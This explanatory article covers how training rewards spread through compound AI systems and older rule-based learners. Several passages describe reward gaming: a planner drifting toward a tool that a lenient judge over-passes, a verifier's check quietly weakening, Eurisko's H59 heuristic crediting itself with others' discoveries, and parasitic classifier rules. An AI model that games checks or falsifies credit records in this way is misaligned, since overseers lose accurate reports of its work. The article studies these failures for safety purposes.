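# Where optimization pressure lands in modular and compound AI systems

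## What is a compound AI system, and what does it mean to optimize one?

A compound AI system does a task through several interacting components, such as language models, search tools, a memory and the code that connects them. Examples include a chatbot that can search the web and a coding assistant that runs its own tests. Matei Zaharia and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 to distinguish these systems from a single model that maps an input straight to an output. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) adopts their definition and applies it to work that goes by other names, such as multi-agent systems and language model pipelines.

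Optimizing such a system means changing it so that it scores higher on some measure. Lee and colleagues define the goal as finding the version of the whole system whose final answers score highest on average across all the training questions. The score depends only on the final answers, but optimization changes particular components, often just one.

### One system and its components

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a small system called AgentFlow in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*. Suppose a user asks it which of two bridges is longer, and by what percentage. The planner, a language model, reads the question, sets a sub-goal (find the length of the first bridge) and picks a tool for it. The executor calls the tool and returns the result. The verifier reads the result and the memory, and outputs yes or no depending on whether they contain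 enough to answer the question. If the output is no, a fixed rule writes the turn into memory and the planner takes another turn. If the output is yes, or the turns run out, the generator writes the answer from the question and the memory.

The planner is this system's orchestrator. It splits up the task and selects which other components to call. Its options are three kinds of search, a tool that writes and runs Python code, and a plain language model, which is the default solver when no outside tool would help. The scaffold is ordinary program code that passes text between components and stops the loop.

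Some parts of a compound AI system have weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training. These parts usually also have a prompt, which is a set of written instructions for the model's job. The other parts are ordinary code.

| Component of AgentFlow | What it consists of | What happens to it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Weights and a prompt | The weights change |
| Executor, verifier, generator | Weights and a prompt each | Frozen |
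| Default solver | Weights and a prompt | Frozen |
| Python tool | A model that writes code, an interpreter that runs it | Frozen |
| Search tools | Outside services, reached through code | Outside the developers' control |
| Memory | A fixed update rule and the text it stores | The rule stays, the text is new for each question |
| Scaffold | Plain code | Fixed |

The planner, executor, verifier and generator all start from the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Li and colleagues trained only the planner.

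"Trained" and "frozen" apply strictly only to components with weights. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains a frozen model as one that receives no gradient updates, so its weights don't change. The nearest thing to training a prompt is having a person or a program rewrite it, and the nearest thing for code is having somebody edit it. A memory's contents can grow while its update rule stays fixed, so the behaviour of a system that keeps its memory between sessions can drift for months without a change to any weight. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers adapt such systems after their initial training, counts most memory of this sort as one of an agent's tools, which can adapt while the central model stays frozen.

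A frozen component can still behave differently over time because its inputs can change. Lee and colleagues describe each component as *Y = f(X; Θ)*, where the output *Y* depends on the input *X* and the component's parameters *Θ*, which include both its weights and its prompt. Freezing a component fixes *f* and *Θ* but leaves *X* free to vary, just as a pocket calculator gives different answers when people enter different sums.

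### Reward, policy and gradient

Li and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score called a reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. AgentFlow uses an outcome reward, which scores only the final result. A separate language model compares the system's answer with the known correct one and gives a 1 or a 0. Every decision the planner made along the way receives that same score, even though some may have contributed more than others. Working out how much each step or component contributed is the problem of credit assignment.

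The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In AgentFlow, the policy is only the planner.

The training program uses the gradient to change the policy's weights. Lambert splits the gradient into two factors. The first is the direction to nudge the weights to make a given action more likely, and the second is a number for how good the action turned out to be, usually compared with an average. Multiplying the two makes good actions a little more probable and bad ones a little less. Li and colleagues run the system several times on the same question and use the group's mean reward as the average. If two attempts in eight reach the right answer, the update makes the planner's choices in those two more likely, including any poor choice that happened to do no harm.

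This method doesn't need a gradient through Google's search engine, which nobody can compute. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of the planner's choices and of the other components' responses. Only the planner's factors contain the weights being trained, and the rest drop out of the gradient in Lambert's derivation. But those responses still determine which attempts earn a reward, so training fits the planner to the particular executor, verifier and generator around it, including their quirks. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office, coding and research work, makes the same observation about the scaffold, which it calls the harness. The available tools, memory access and execution rules shape what a policy learns to handle, even when only its weights change.

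### Optimization pressure, with gradients and without

Optimization pressure is the tendency of a training or selection process to change a system in whatever way raises the system's score. The AI safety paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls the process that shapes a model, usually some form of gradient descent, the "base optimizer" and distinguishes it from any optimizing that the finished model may do. Because the pressure comes from the process, it can change AgentFlow even if none of AgentFlow's components represents the reward or aims at it.

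Optimization pressure can come from gradients, or from producing variants, scoring them and keeping the best. *LLM-based Optimization of Compound AI Systems* (Lin, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) gives APE, a method for improving prompts, as an example of the second approach. A language model reads sample inputs and outputs and proposes a batch of instructions that might produce those outputs from those inputs. APE scores each instruction, keeps the top ones, has the language model reword them, and repeats until the scores level off.

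Gradient training computes a direction from each attempt and adjusts many weights slightly in that direction, so it needs access to the weights. Selection needs only variants and a score, so it works on closed commercial models and can optimize things that have no gradient, such as a tool's code or the order in which components run. Some methods fall in between. In TextGrad, one language model criticizes each component's part in a failure, and another uses the criticism to rewrite the prompt. These criticisms are called textual gradients, but they are advice written in English and involve no derivatives.

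People also apply selection, probably more often than any algorithm does. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Among the deployed systems whose builders described their prompts, 79% used prompts that people wrote, sometimes with a language model's help, and 9% used an automatic prompt optimizer. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark and relied on methods such as user feedback and side-by-side trials of two versions. A developer who tries five prompts and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints is doing by hand what APE does automatically, but with a less precise score.

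In the same study, 59% of the deployed agents coordinated more than one model, although only 22 respondents answered that question. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models without changing their weights. Five fine-tuned a model on examples, at least for some clients, and four of those five combined it with off-the-shelf models, so their systems mixed trained and frozen components. One team used models trained for its purpose with reinforcement learning. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and is a year old, but a newer count from one engineering field looks similar. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) covered 115 agent systems for chip design and found scaffold mechanisms such as memory, loops and search in 88 and optimization of the model in 23. Only three used reinforcement learning, all from 2026. Academic work on optimization leans further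 towards changing weights, with ten of the 26 methods in Lee and colleagues' survey requiring fine-tuning.

In most deployed products, then, builders apply optimization pressure to prompts and code, while the model's provider has already trained the weights on its own objectives. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and scaffolds had become so dependent on one model's behavior that switching to a newer, better model could break the workflow. One team kept an old model running alongside its replacement for that reason.

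### How training one component alters another

Training can alter a component that nobody set out to train, and it can do so by three routes.

Optimizing one component can change the inputs that another receives. For example, a planner that learns to write narrower sub-goals sends the search tool different queries, so the tool returns different pages. Optimization can also change how often the system uses the other component, and for what. If a planner learns to send all arithmetic to the Python tool, the default solver gets only the questions that involve no calculation. If the planner and a worker share weights, an update that improves the planner also changes the worker.

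Shared weights are more common than the diagrams in papers suggest, because a diagram with separate boxes for planner and worker may depict one model with two prompts. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains one such model, whose role is set only by the prompt. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) uses an actor to write a formal problem description, a judge to assess it and an editor to repair it. Each role has a small set of its own parameters, but the three share about 95% of their parameters, so training the actor also changes most of the judge. AgentFlow avoids this because its verifier keeps the original weights while the planner's copy is trained.

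In Lee and colleagues' formula, changing a component's inputs changes *X*. Changing how it is used changes the connections, which they describe as switching on and off depending on the question and the intermediate results. Updating weights it shares with other components changes *Θ* itself, so the component was never frozen, even if the developer meant it to be.

The developer can separate the cases by rerunning the questions used to test the component before training. If the component shares weights with the one that changed, its answers may differ, and the test has some chance of catching the difference. If only its inputs or its use have changed, it will answer the old questions as it did before, apart from random variation in sampling, and the test will miss the change in its behaviour inside the system.

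The influence can also start from a tool rather than the planner. Jiang and colleagues devote one of their four categories to methods that freeze the central model and train its tools on signals from that model's output. A search component trained this way learns to return whatever documents lead the frozen model to good answers. The frozen model's answers then change because it reads different documents.

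### Why the difference matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of the evidence about it comes from tests, which often examine one component, typically the central language model, while the reward often goes to the whole system, as in AgentFlow. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes another method that gives every agent the full team reward.

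*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures on testing. It documents 30 widely used agents, using public information up to the end of 2025, and reports few safety evaluations of the whole agent as opposed to the base model inside it. Only four products had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's abilities and risks) specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Companies may run tests that they do not publish, so these figures are a better measure of disclosure than of how thoroughly companies test.

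Component tests are still useful. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a flaw found in one of those models can affect many products. But a test of AgentFlow's verifier alone gives the same result before and after the planner's training, because the verifier's weights never change. During that training, the planner could learn to phrase its sub-goals in a way that gets the verifier to say "yes" on weak evidence. If the final answers were still right often enough to keep the reward high, neither the verifier's own test nor the training reward would show that the check had weakened.

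Official and expert guidance has begun to recommend testing compound systems as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies that deploy several agents together to test for behaviour that emerges from their interaction, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the same advice and acknowledges that this testing is demanding. The tester has to assemble all the agents as they will be deployed, put them in a closed environment with their infrastructure, and let them interact over many rounds, because such failures take time to build up. For many products, nobody is well placed to do this. For example, Staufer and colleagues note that when business customers assemble their own agents on a platform, the platform's owner cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot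 inspect the model.

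## How does a reward for the whole system reach its components?

An outcome reward is a single number that arrives only after the last component has finished. The training program has to turn this number into changes to particular weights or prompts. The possible changes depend on how the components jointly produce a run, which is one attempt at a task, from the question to the final answer.

### What the gradient leaves out

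Li and colleagues express the probability of an AgentFlow run as the product of the probabilities of its steps. For a run of two turns, leaving out the question and the memory to keep it short, the formula is:

*P(run) = π(a₁) E(e₁ | a₁) V(v₁ | e₁) × π(a₂) E(e₂ | a₂) V(v₂ | e₂) × G(o)*

Here π is the planner's policy, which writes an action *a*. The frozen components are the executor *E*, which returns a result *e*; the verifier *V*, which returns a verdict *v*; and the generator *G*, which writes the answer *o*.

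Training tries to raise *J*, the average reward. This is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability times its reward *R*. The planner's weights affect *J* only through the probabilities. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The gradient therefore has a separate term for each factor above. The terms for *E*, *V* and *G* do not contain the planner's weights, so their slopes are zero, which leaves:

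*∇J = average over runs of R × [∇ log π(a₁) + ∇ log π(a₂)]*

The frozen components have dropped out, so training leaves *P(e | a)*, the executor's response to a given action, as it was. But how often each result occurs in the running system also depends on the planner:

*P(e) = sum over a of P(e | a) π(a)*

Training changes *π(a)*, so *P(e)* moves too, towards the results that tend to come with a high reward.

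### Two frozen tools and a frozen judge

Suppose a planner sends each question to tool A or tool B, and at first picks each half the time. A frozen judge passes or fails the tool's answer, and a pass earns a reward of 1. The judge passes 70% of A's answers and 90% of B's, but A is right 70% of the time and B only 60%.

Let π be the probability of picking B. The pass rate is 0.7(1 − π) + 0.9π, which is 80% at the start. The planner stores its leaning towards B as a number *z*, which starts at 0, and the usual formula π = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a probability. The slope of π with respect to *z* is π(1 − π), so the first policy gradient is:

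*π(1 − π)(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05*

The training program isn't given the two pass rates, but it reaches the same figure on average by sampling. Half the runs pick B, and 90% of those pass. Each pass pushes *z* up by 0.5, which adds 0.225 to the average push over all runs. The other half pick A, and 70% of those pass. Each pass pushes *z* down by 0.5, which subtracts 0.175. The net average push is 0.05 upward.

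With a step size of 1, *z* rises to 0.05 and B's share rises to about 51.2%. The pass rate goes up by a quarter of a point and true accuracy drops by about an eighth of a point. The gradient stays positive as long as the planner sends anything to A, so further steps move the planner towards using B for everything.

| | Share sent to B | Judge's pass rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 65% |
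| After training on the judge's verdicts | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| After training on true correctness | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The tools and the judge are the same as before. The judge always passed too many of B's answers, but at first only half the answers it judged came from B. The planner now sends everything to B, so the gap between the pass rate and the share of answers that are actually correct has doubled, from 15 points to 30.

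Credit assignment is easy in this example because each run contains one decision. Most runs contain many decisions, often made by more than one component, and there are several ways to divide a reward among them.

### Gradients that cross from one component to another

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works backwards from the error in the output to compute how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. It can cross from one component into another if every operation between them is differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a tiny, computable change in the output. The calculation multiplies the slopes of these operations together. A component in the middle can stay frozen, but its slope is still included, so the component before it gets direct information about which small changes in its output would reduce the error.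 With a policy gradient, it can get that information only by trial and error.

Choices break this chain because a slight change in a component's scores usually leaves its choice the same. If a search component picks five documents out of twenty, nudging one document's relevance score usually leaves the same five selected, so the slope of the error with respect to that score is zero. *CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with a "straight-through" estimator. The system selects the top documents outright on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the training program computes slopes as if the system had blended all the documents in proportion to their scores. The error in the final answer can then train both the generator and the part that encodes the question for searching. The compressor, which turns documents into short sets of vectors, stays frozen so that the developers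 need to process the whole collection only once.

He et al. tested CLaRa's search component on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. The right documents were always among the candidates, and CLaRa ranked 96.21% of them in its top five without training on labels showing which documents were relevant. The best baseline trained on such labels reached 85.93%. This advantage did not carry over to CLaRa's answers. With ordinary search results, the same version averaged 34.32 across four question sets on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. A version with a different starting point reached 40.30 using documents compressed sixteenfold, while the best competing system read full text and reached 41.96.

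The estimator also has a built-in error, because its slopes are computed for a blend that the system never used. *Re³Rank* (2026), which applies the same method to reasoning text that one component writes and another reads, describes the estimator as biased but low in variance, meaning that its estimates are consistently somewhat off but vary little from sample to sample. Developers also need access to the internals of every component on the path, which rules out commercial models that they can reach only by sending text.

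### One score for every decision

Broadcasting gives every decision in a run the same score, without working out how much each contributed. AgentFlow's training program takes each run's reward, subtracts the mean for the group of runs on the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two runs in eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful run scores +1.73 and each failed run −0.58. Broadcasting therefore reinforces everything the trained policy wrote in a successful run, including text that nobody graded. If all eight runs succeed, or all fail, their rewards are identical and the group provides no signal.

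Broadcasting the reward works if there are enough runs for the irrelevant parts to average out. A pointless remark should appear in failed runs about as often as in successful ones, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* argues that the effect of any one decision becomes harder to separate from noise as runs grow longer. The survey's argument is qualitative and gives no rate. Broadcasting can still work well in runs of moderate length. AgentFlow, which uses it, beat the best comparison systems by an average of 14.9% on search tasks.

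Broadcasting can also reward a component that makes the system worse. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of language models in which a "thinker" writes out reasoning and a "solver" reads it and answers. In some pairs, the solver did better alone. Under a shared reward, the thinker in such a pair would still get full credit each time the solver succeeded in spite of it.

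Preference learning spreads credit in much the same way. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a model trains on pairs of outputs, one of which somebody preferred, and the training makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, extend this to whole systems with a method called SysDPO. They draw the system as a graph with an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. One of their systems responds to requests such as "three images of a cat getting angrier". A language model writes three captions, and an image model draws a picture from each. The probability of the whole result is again a product:

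*P(captions and images) = P(captions | request) × P(image₁ | caption₁) × P(image₂ | caption₂) × P(image₃ | caption₃)*

Taking logarithms splits the training objective into one part per component, so a preference between two sets of pictures can train both the caption model and the image model, even though only text passes between them. The same multiplier scales every part, so if the preferred set came from poor captions and a lucky sample from the image model, training makes the poor captions more likely too.

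SysDPO needs a graph of components without loops and a way to compute the probability of each component's output. Diffusion-based image models don't provide that probability, so Wang and colleagues optimize a bound on the objective instead. They prove that the method recovers the true preferences in an ideal case where every possible intermediate output has some chance of appearing in the training data, but real datasets cover far fewer outputs.

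Wang and colleagues trained each half of the image system separately and then both together. They used a scoring model to measure how often the three pictures came out in the right order.

| What they trained | Pictures in the right order |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Image model only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
| Both | 73% |

Generating four sets without any training and keeping the best-scoring one reached 67%, so selection alone could achieve much of the gain. Most of the benefit of training came from the first component, because the image model can't fix the order of the captions it receives. In a second system, where one language model drafted an answer and another revised it, training the later component helped more. An automatic judge preferred the untrained system's answers to the dataset's reference answers 12.8% of the time. Training only the drafter raised this to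 16.0%, only the reviser to 18.1%, and both to 19.8%. The reviser sees the original question as well as the draft, so it can repair a poor draft.

### Running the system again

A difference reward measures a component's contribution by comparing two runs:

*credit = reward of the full run − reward of the run without that contribution*

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that finding out what would have happened otherwise requires developers to either run the task again or estimate the outcome with a model. Only six of the 69 papers it covers deal with several agents.

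Li, Tian and colleagues apply the idea to their thinker by having the solver answer the question again without the thinker's notes. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the thinker gets 1 when its notes turn a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when they do the reverse, and 0 when they make no difference. The solver can't receive credit this way, because without it there is no answer to grade. Instead, it trains on a blend of the team's result and its own result when working alone.

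Difference rewards did not consistently beat a shared reward. With one 7-billion-parameter model in both roles, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 77.6% with difference rewards and 75.4% with a shared reward. On AMC23, a contest set, difference rewards scored 45.0% and the shared reward 57.5%, but AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the gap is five problems. The comparison also favours difference rewards because it allowed them more compute for the extra graded runs they needed.

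Removing a contribution also gives the components downstream an input they would seldom see in normal use, such as an empty message where a plan should be. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that this can bias the credit, and that more runs don't reduce the bias. The credit for every alternative at a given decision shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of those alternatives doesn't change, but comparisons between different components become unreliable.

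Their own method, C3, replaces a message instead of removing it. It restarts the run from just before the message, has the same component write several alternatives, and runs the rest of the system several times from each. An alternative's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the others. Suppose a planner writes two plans and the system runs four times from each. If the first plan leads to three right answers and the second to one, their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so their credits are +0.5 and −0.5.

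Chen, Sun and colleagues checked these credits against a reference that continued each alternative sixteen times. C3 used four continuations, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to improve. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic, a model trained on the same runs to predict each message's value. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a team trained with a broadcasting method. That test cut responses off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a limit of 2,048 tokens, and only one training run per method, C3 improved on the starting model by just 2.26 points across four benchmarks.

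Rewinding works only if the program can restore everything that affects what happens next, including memory, tool results and the choice of which component acts. It can do that for a mathematics problem, but not after an agent has sent an email. Old logs are no substitute because, as the orchestration survey points out, if an orchestrator always hands a certain kind of task to a helper, its logs contain no example of what would have happened otherwise.

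Assigning credit in long chains is difficult even with perfect rewinding. Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations for each opening decision into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents and 0.01 for a chain of ten. Most of the drop occurred because the opening agent's choice of words made almost no difference to the final reward, so there was little to rank. When chance hides a real difference, *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) offers a partial remedy by fixing the random numbers used downstream, so that the compared runs differ only in the decision under study. This requires tools that return the same result each time or whose results developers have saved.

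More accurate credit doesn't correct a bad reward. In the two-tool example, C3 would correctly estimate that the judge scores choosing B 0.2 higher than choosing A, and the planner would move to B with fewer wasted samples.

### Learned local rewards

Finishing the run several times for every decision takes a lot of compute. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by using such reruns to train a local reward for each component, which scores that component's output without running the rest of the system.

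To build one, the program runs the system as far as the component and samples two outputs. It finishes the run several times from each and marks the output with the higher average final reward as the better one. A language model then learns from many such pairs to give the better output the higher score. The aim is a property that Wu and colleagues call local-global alignment, where "alignment" means only agreement with the system's score. For any input *x* to the component and any two outputs *y⁺* and *y⁻*:

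*if local(x, y⁺) ≥ local(x, y⁻), then average R after y⁺ ≥ average R after y⁻*

If this holds, any change that raises the local reward also raises the expected final reward or leaves it unchanged. Each component can then improve by whatever method suits it, such as reinforcement learning for weights or search for prompts. Optimas updates one component at a time and keeps a change only if the whole system scores better on a small validation set.

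A local reward is accurate only for the system that produced its training pairs. When one component changes, the outputs from earlier components that used to help it may stop helping, and later components receive unfamiliar inputs. Optimas collects a small batch of new pairs after each change to keep the local rewards up to date.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, changing one component at a time leads to a system that no single change would improve, though two changes made together still might. Suppose one component writes dates in a clumsy format and another reads them. A better format would improve the system, but switching only one component would break the system, so the process never adopts the better format.

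Optimas beat the best competing method by an average relative margin of 11.92% across five systems, which handled tasks such as product recommendation, medical questions and code. Its local rewards were useful without being especially accurate. Given two outputs, they ranked the one with the higher expected final reward first 78% of the time on average, from 65% in the medical system to 91% in the coding system.

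The local rewards also picked up the biases of the final metric. HotpotQA's F1 score penalizes extra words, so the local reward for the component that writes the answer learned to score short outputs higher. The optimized prompt then instructed the component to keep its answers short, although nobody had asked for brevity.

### Criticism passed backwards

TextGrad can also pass written criticism backwards from one component to the next. Suppose a language model answers a question using a prompt, and another model evaluates the answer. TextGrad then makes three more calls to a language model. The model first reads the answer and its evaluation, and writes how the answer should change. It then reads the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and writes how the prompt should change. Finally, it rewrites the prompt. In a larger system, TextGrad repeats the feedback step for each connection, working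 backwards from the end, and a component that sends its output to several others receives criticism from all of them.

A small enough step along a numerical gradient is guaranteed to raise the score, but following written advice is not. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that current language models can reason about the individual parts of a system well enough to give useful advice. Its best-known result supports this assumption for a single part. Revising answers in this way raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions from 51% to 55%. That test had only one answer to improve, so it provides little evidence about passing blame along a chain of components.

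The evidence from longer chains is less favourable. When Wu and colleagues applied TextGrad to their HotpotQA system, F1 fell from 33.80 to 24.86. They also showed GPT-4o twenty examples and asked it to score component outputs, much as TextGrad's critic models must. It gave the more helpful output the higher score 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. However, Wu and colleagues developed a rival method, and TextGrad slightly improved their biomedical search system.

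One source of error is that the critic gets too little information. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) shows that when several inputs feed one step, TextGrad generates feedback on each input without using the others. If a summary is wrong because one of two search results was wrong, the critic can't compare the two results and may recommend changing the query that worked.

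Feedback can also degrade as it passes through more steps. In *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) lengthened a code-writing pipeline from four steps to twenty by adding ones such as reformatting and tidying. TextGrad's feedback messages grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000, because each step added its own comments to what it received. Summarizing kept the messages short but removed details, so that advice to fix a particular undefined variable became advice to improve code quality, and the share of components that improved after feedback fell from 36% to 5%. The added steps were artificial, so the exact rates may not apply to real systems of that length.

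The paper's method, Textual Equilibrium Propagation (TEP), avoids the long chain. In its free phase, each component has its own critic, which scores the component's output for qualities such as clarity and completeness and suggests changes to its prompt until the scores level off. In the nudged phase, small edits steer each prompt towards the final task. The program keeps an edit only if the system's validation score doesn't fall. In the stretched pipeline, the share of components that improved fell only from 37% to 33%.

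On HotpotQA, TEP reached an F1 of 48.72, compared with 33.92 for plain step-by-step prompting. When Chen, Deng and colleagues removed the nudged phase, so that each prompt was optimized only against its own critic's criteria, F1 fell to 22.3. The system did worse than it would have with no optimization, even though every component satisfied its local criteria.

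## How did early cognitive architectures divide credit, and what went wrong?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and rules meant to produce intelligent behaviour across many tasks. Only the knowledge stored in it changes. Much of that knowledge consists of small if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to add two digits, look up their sum". Several rules may fit the same situation, so the program keeps a number for each rule and uses it to decide which one acts. Adjusting these numbers after a success or a failure is the credit assignment problem again, with hundreds of tiny components in place of a planner and its tools.

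Of the four older systems described here, only ACT-R is strictly a cognitive architecture. Holland's classifier systems, Lenat's Eurisko and Baum's Hayek are learning programs that follow a similar pattern. When their designers write about bids, payments and wealth, they mean arithmetic on stored numbers.

### Classifier systems and the bucket brigade

John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, hold a list of messages and a population of rules called classifiers. A message is a string of 0s and 1s. A rule's condition is a string of the same length that may also contain the wildcard #, so the condition 1#0 matches the messages 100 and 110. A rule whose condition matches a message can post a new message, which may trigger other rules on the next cycle or cause an action in the outside world.

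The list has room for only some of the new messages, so the matching rules compete by bidding. *Method of controlling a classifier system*, a late-1980s patent by Holland and Burks, gives each rule a "strength" and makes its bid proportional to that strength. The bid also rises with the specificity of the rule's condition and with the bids behind the messages it responds to. The highest bidders post their messages, and each transfers strength equal to its bid to the rules whose messages it used. When the system reaches a goal, the rules active then receive an external reward. This method, known as the bucket brigade, passes credit backwards from rule to rule.

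Suppose rules A, B and C always fire in that order. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. C's action earns a reward of 50. No rule in the chain receives A's bid.

| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After run 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

The reward begins to reach B on the second run and A on the third. If the runs continued, all three strengths would approach 500, where each rule receives 50 and passes on 50. No central program has to work out how much each rule contributed. But the method is slow, because the first rule in a chain of twenty gains nothing until the twentieth run. Holland and Burks propose generating extra rules that carry credit back to the early steps faster.

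This works well if each reward has one obvious recipient, but rewards in a classifier system usually don't have one. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) point out in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that many classifiers are active at once and generally share the reward. A rule can therefore profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the system worse.

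Suppose three rules share a reward of 60 equally and succeed in 90% of runs, so each receives 18 a run on average. A fourth rule with a broad condition joins them, bids 5 every time, and interferes enough to lower the success rate to 80%. The average total reward falls from 54 to 48 a run, and each of the three useful rules now receives 12, a third less than before. The fourth rule also receives 12, which leaves it a gain of 7 after its bid, so it grows stronger and wins more auctions. It also spreads, because the program uses strong rules as patterns for new ones.

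As safeguards, Holland and Burks tax rules so that unproductive ones lose strength, and they keep the system's total strength constant by running all rewards and taxes through a central treasury. Neither safeguard stops this kind of parasite, because its income easily covers the taxes and a constant total doesn't determine how strength should be divided among the rules. Baum and Durdanovic concluded that classifier systems had never managed to chain rules together to solve interesting problems. They had a rival method to promote, but they also cite a 1989 review by Wilson and Goldberg in support.

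### ACT-R and credit by the clock

ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University as a theory of human thought, has no payments between rules. When a reward arrives, the program updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward:

*U(n) = U(n−1) + α[R(n) − U(n−1)]*

Here *U(n)* is the rule's utility after its *n*th update, α is the learning rate, and *R(n)* is the reward minus the number of seconds since the rule fired. When several rules match, the program adds random noise to each utility and fires the rule with the highest total.

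Suppose two rules each have a utility of 5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the reward is 10. For the rule that fired 2 seconds before the reward, *R* is 8, so its utility rises to 5 + 0.2 × (8 − 5) = 5.6. For the rule that fired 6 seconds before, *R* is 4, so its utility falls to 5 + 0.2 × (4 − 5) = 4.8. The formula doesn't include what either rule did, so the later rule gains and the earlier one loses even if the earlier rule retrieved the fact that solved the problem and the later one only moved attention to the answer box.

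That does limited damage because rules compete mainly with alternatives for the same step, not with rules from other stages of the task. If one way of starting leads to the reward in 6 seconds and another in 9, their utilities approach 4 and 1 over many repetitions, and ACT-R comes to choose the quicker one more often. A pointless rule that wastes half a second lowers the utility of its path by half a point. This puts some pressure on useless rules, although noise can easily hide so small a gap.

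On long tasks, a rule can lose utility even when the run succeeds. A rule that fired 12 seconds before a reward of 10 gets an *R* of −2, and its utility drops from 5 to 3.6. To prevent this, the modeller has to set the reward high enough for the length of the task. But ACT-R is supposed to reproduce human learning, so a mistake in dividing credit counts against it only where people don't make the same mistake.

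### Eurisko and the rule that signed other rules' work

An ACT-R rule cannot read or change its own utility. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had no such restriction. The program was meant to find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, including heuristics for finding better heuristics, so its rules had to be able to inspect and rewrite one another. *EURISKO* (1983) describes each concept and rule as a record with many named entries. One entry, Worth, is a number from 0 to 1000 that rises and falls with how useful the item has proved.

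Eurisko could give a concept the right score but misidentify the reason for it. It designed fleets for a space war game by simulating battles between variant fleets. The Worth of one weapon, the energy gun, fell from 500 to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to it, and ships that relied on it kept losing. From these losses Eurisko derived a rule against having many weapons that cannot hit at some range. The energy gun does have that defect, but it wasn't the main reason for the losses. Lenat still thought the rule was good.

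A more serious failure involved H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko generated for itself. It quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth, and Lenat at first could not see why. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 changed the record from which the program calculated credit, whereas the parasite in a classifier system collects a share that the payment rules do assign to it. H59 also didn't need to represent Worth as a goal, because selection alone favoured a variant that happened to write to the records. Lenat found this manipulation particularly hard to prevent, since the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and so to any safeguard written in it. The solution was a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

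The same kind of search also found loopholes in the war game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and made no difference. Fleets that exploited such loopholes won the game's national tournament in 1981 and, under amended rules, in 1982. Lenat wanted Eurisko to find loopholes in the game's rules but not in its own accounts, and the Worth scores didn't distinguish the two.

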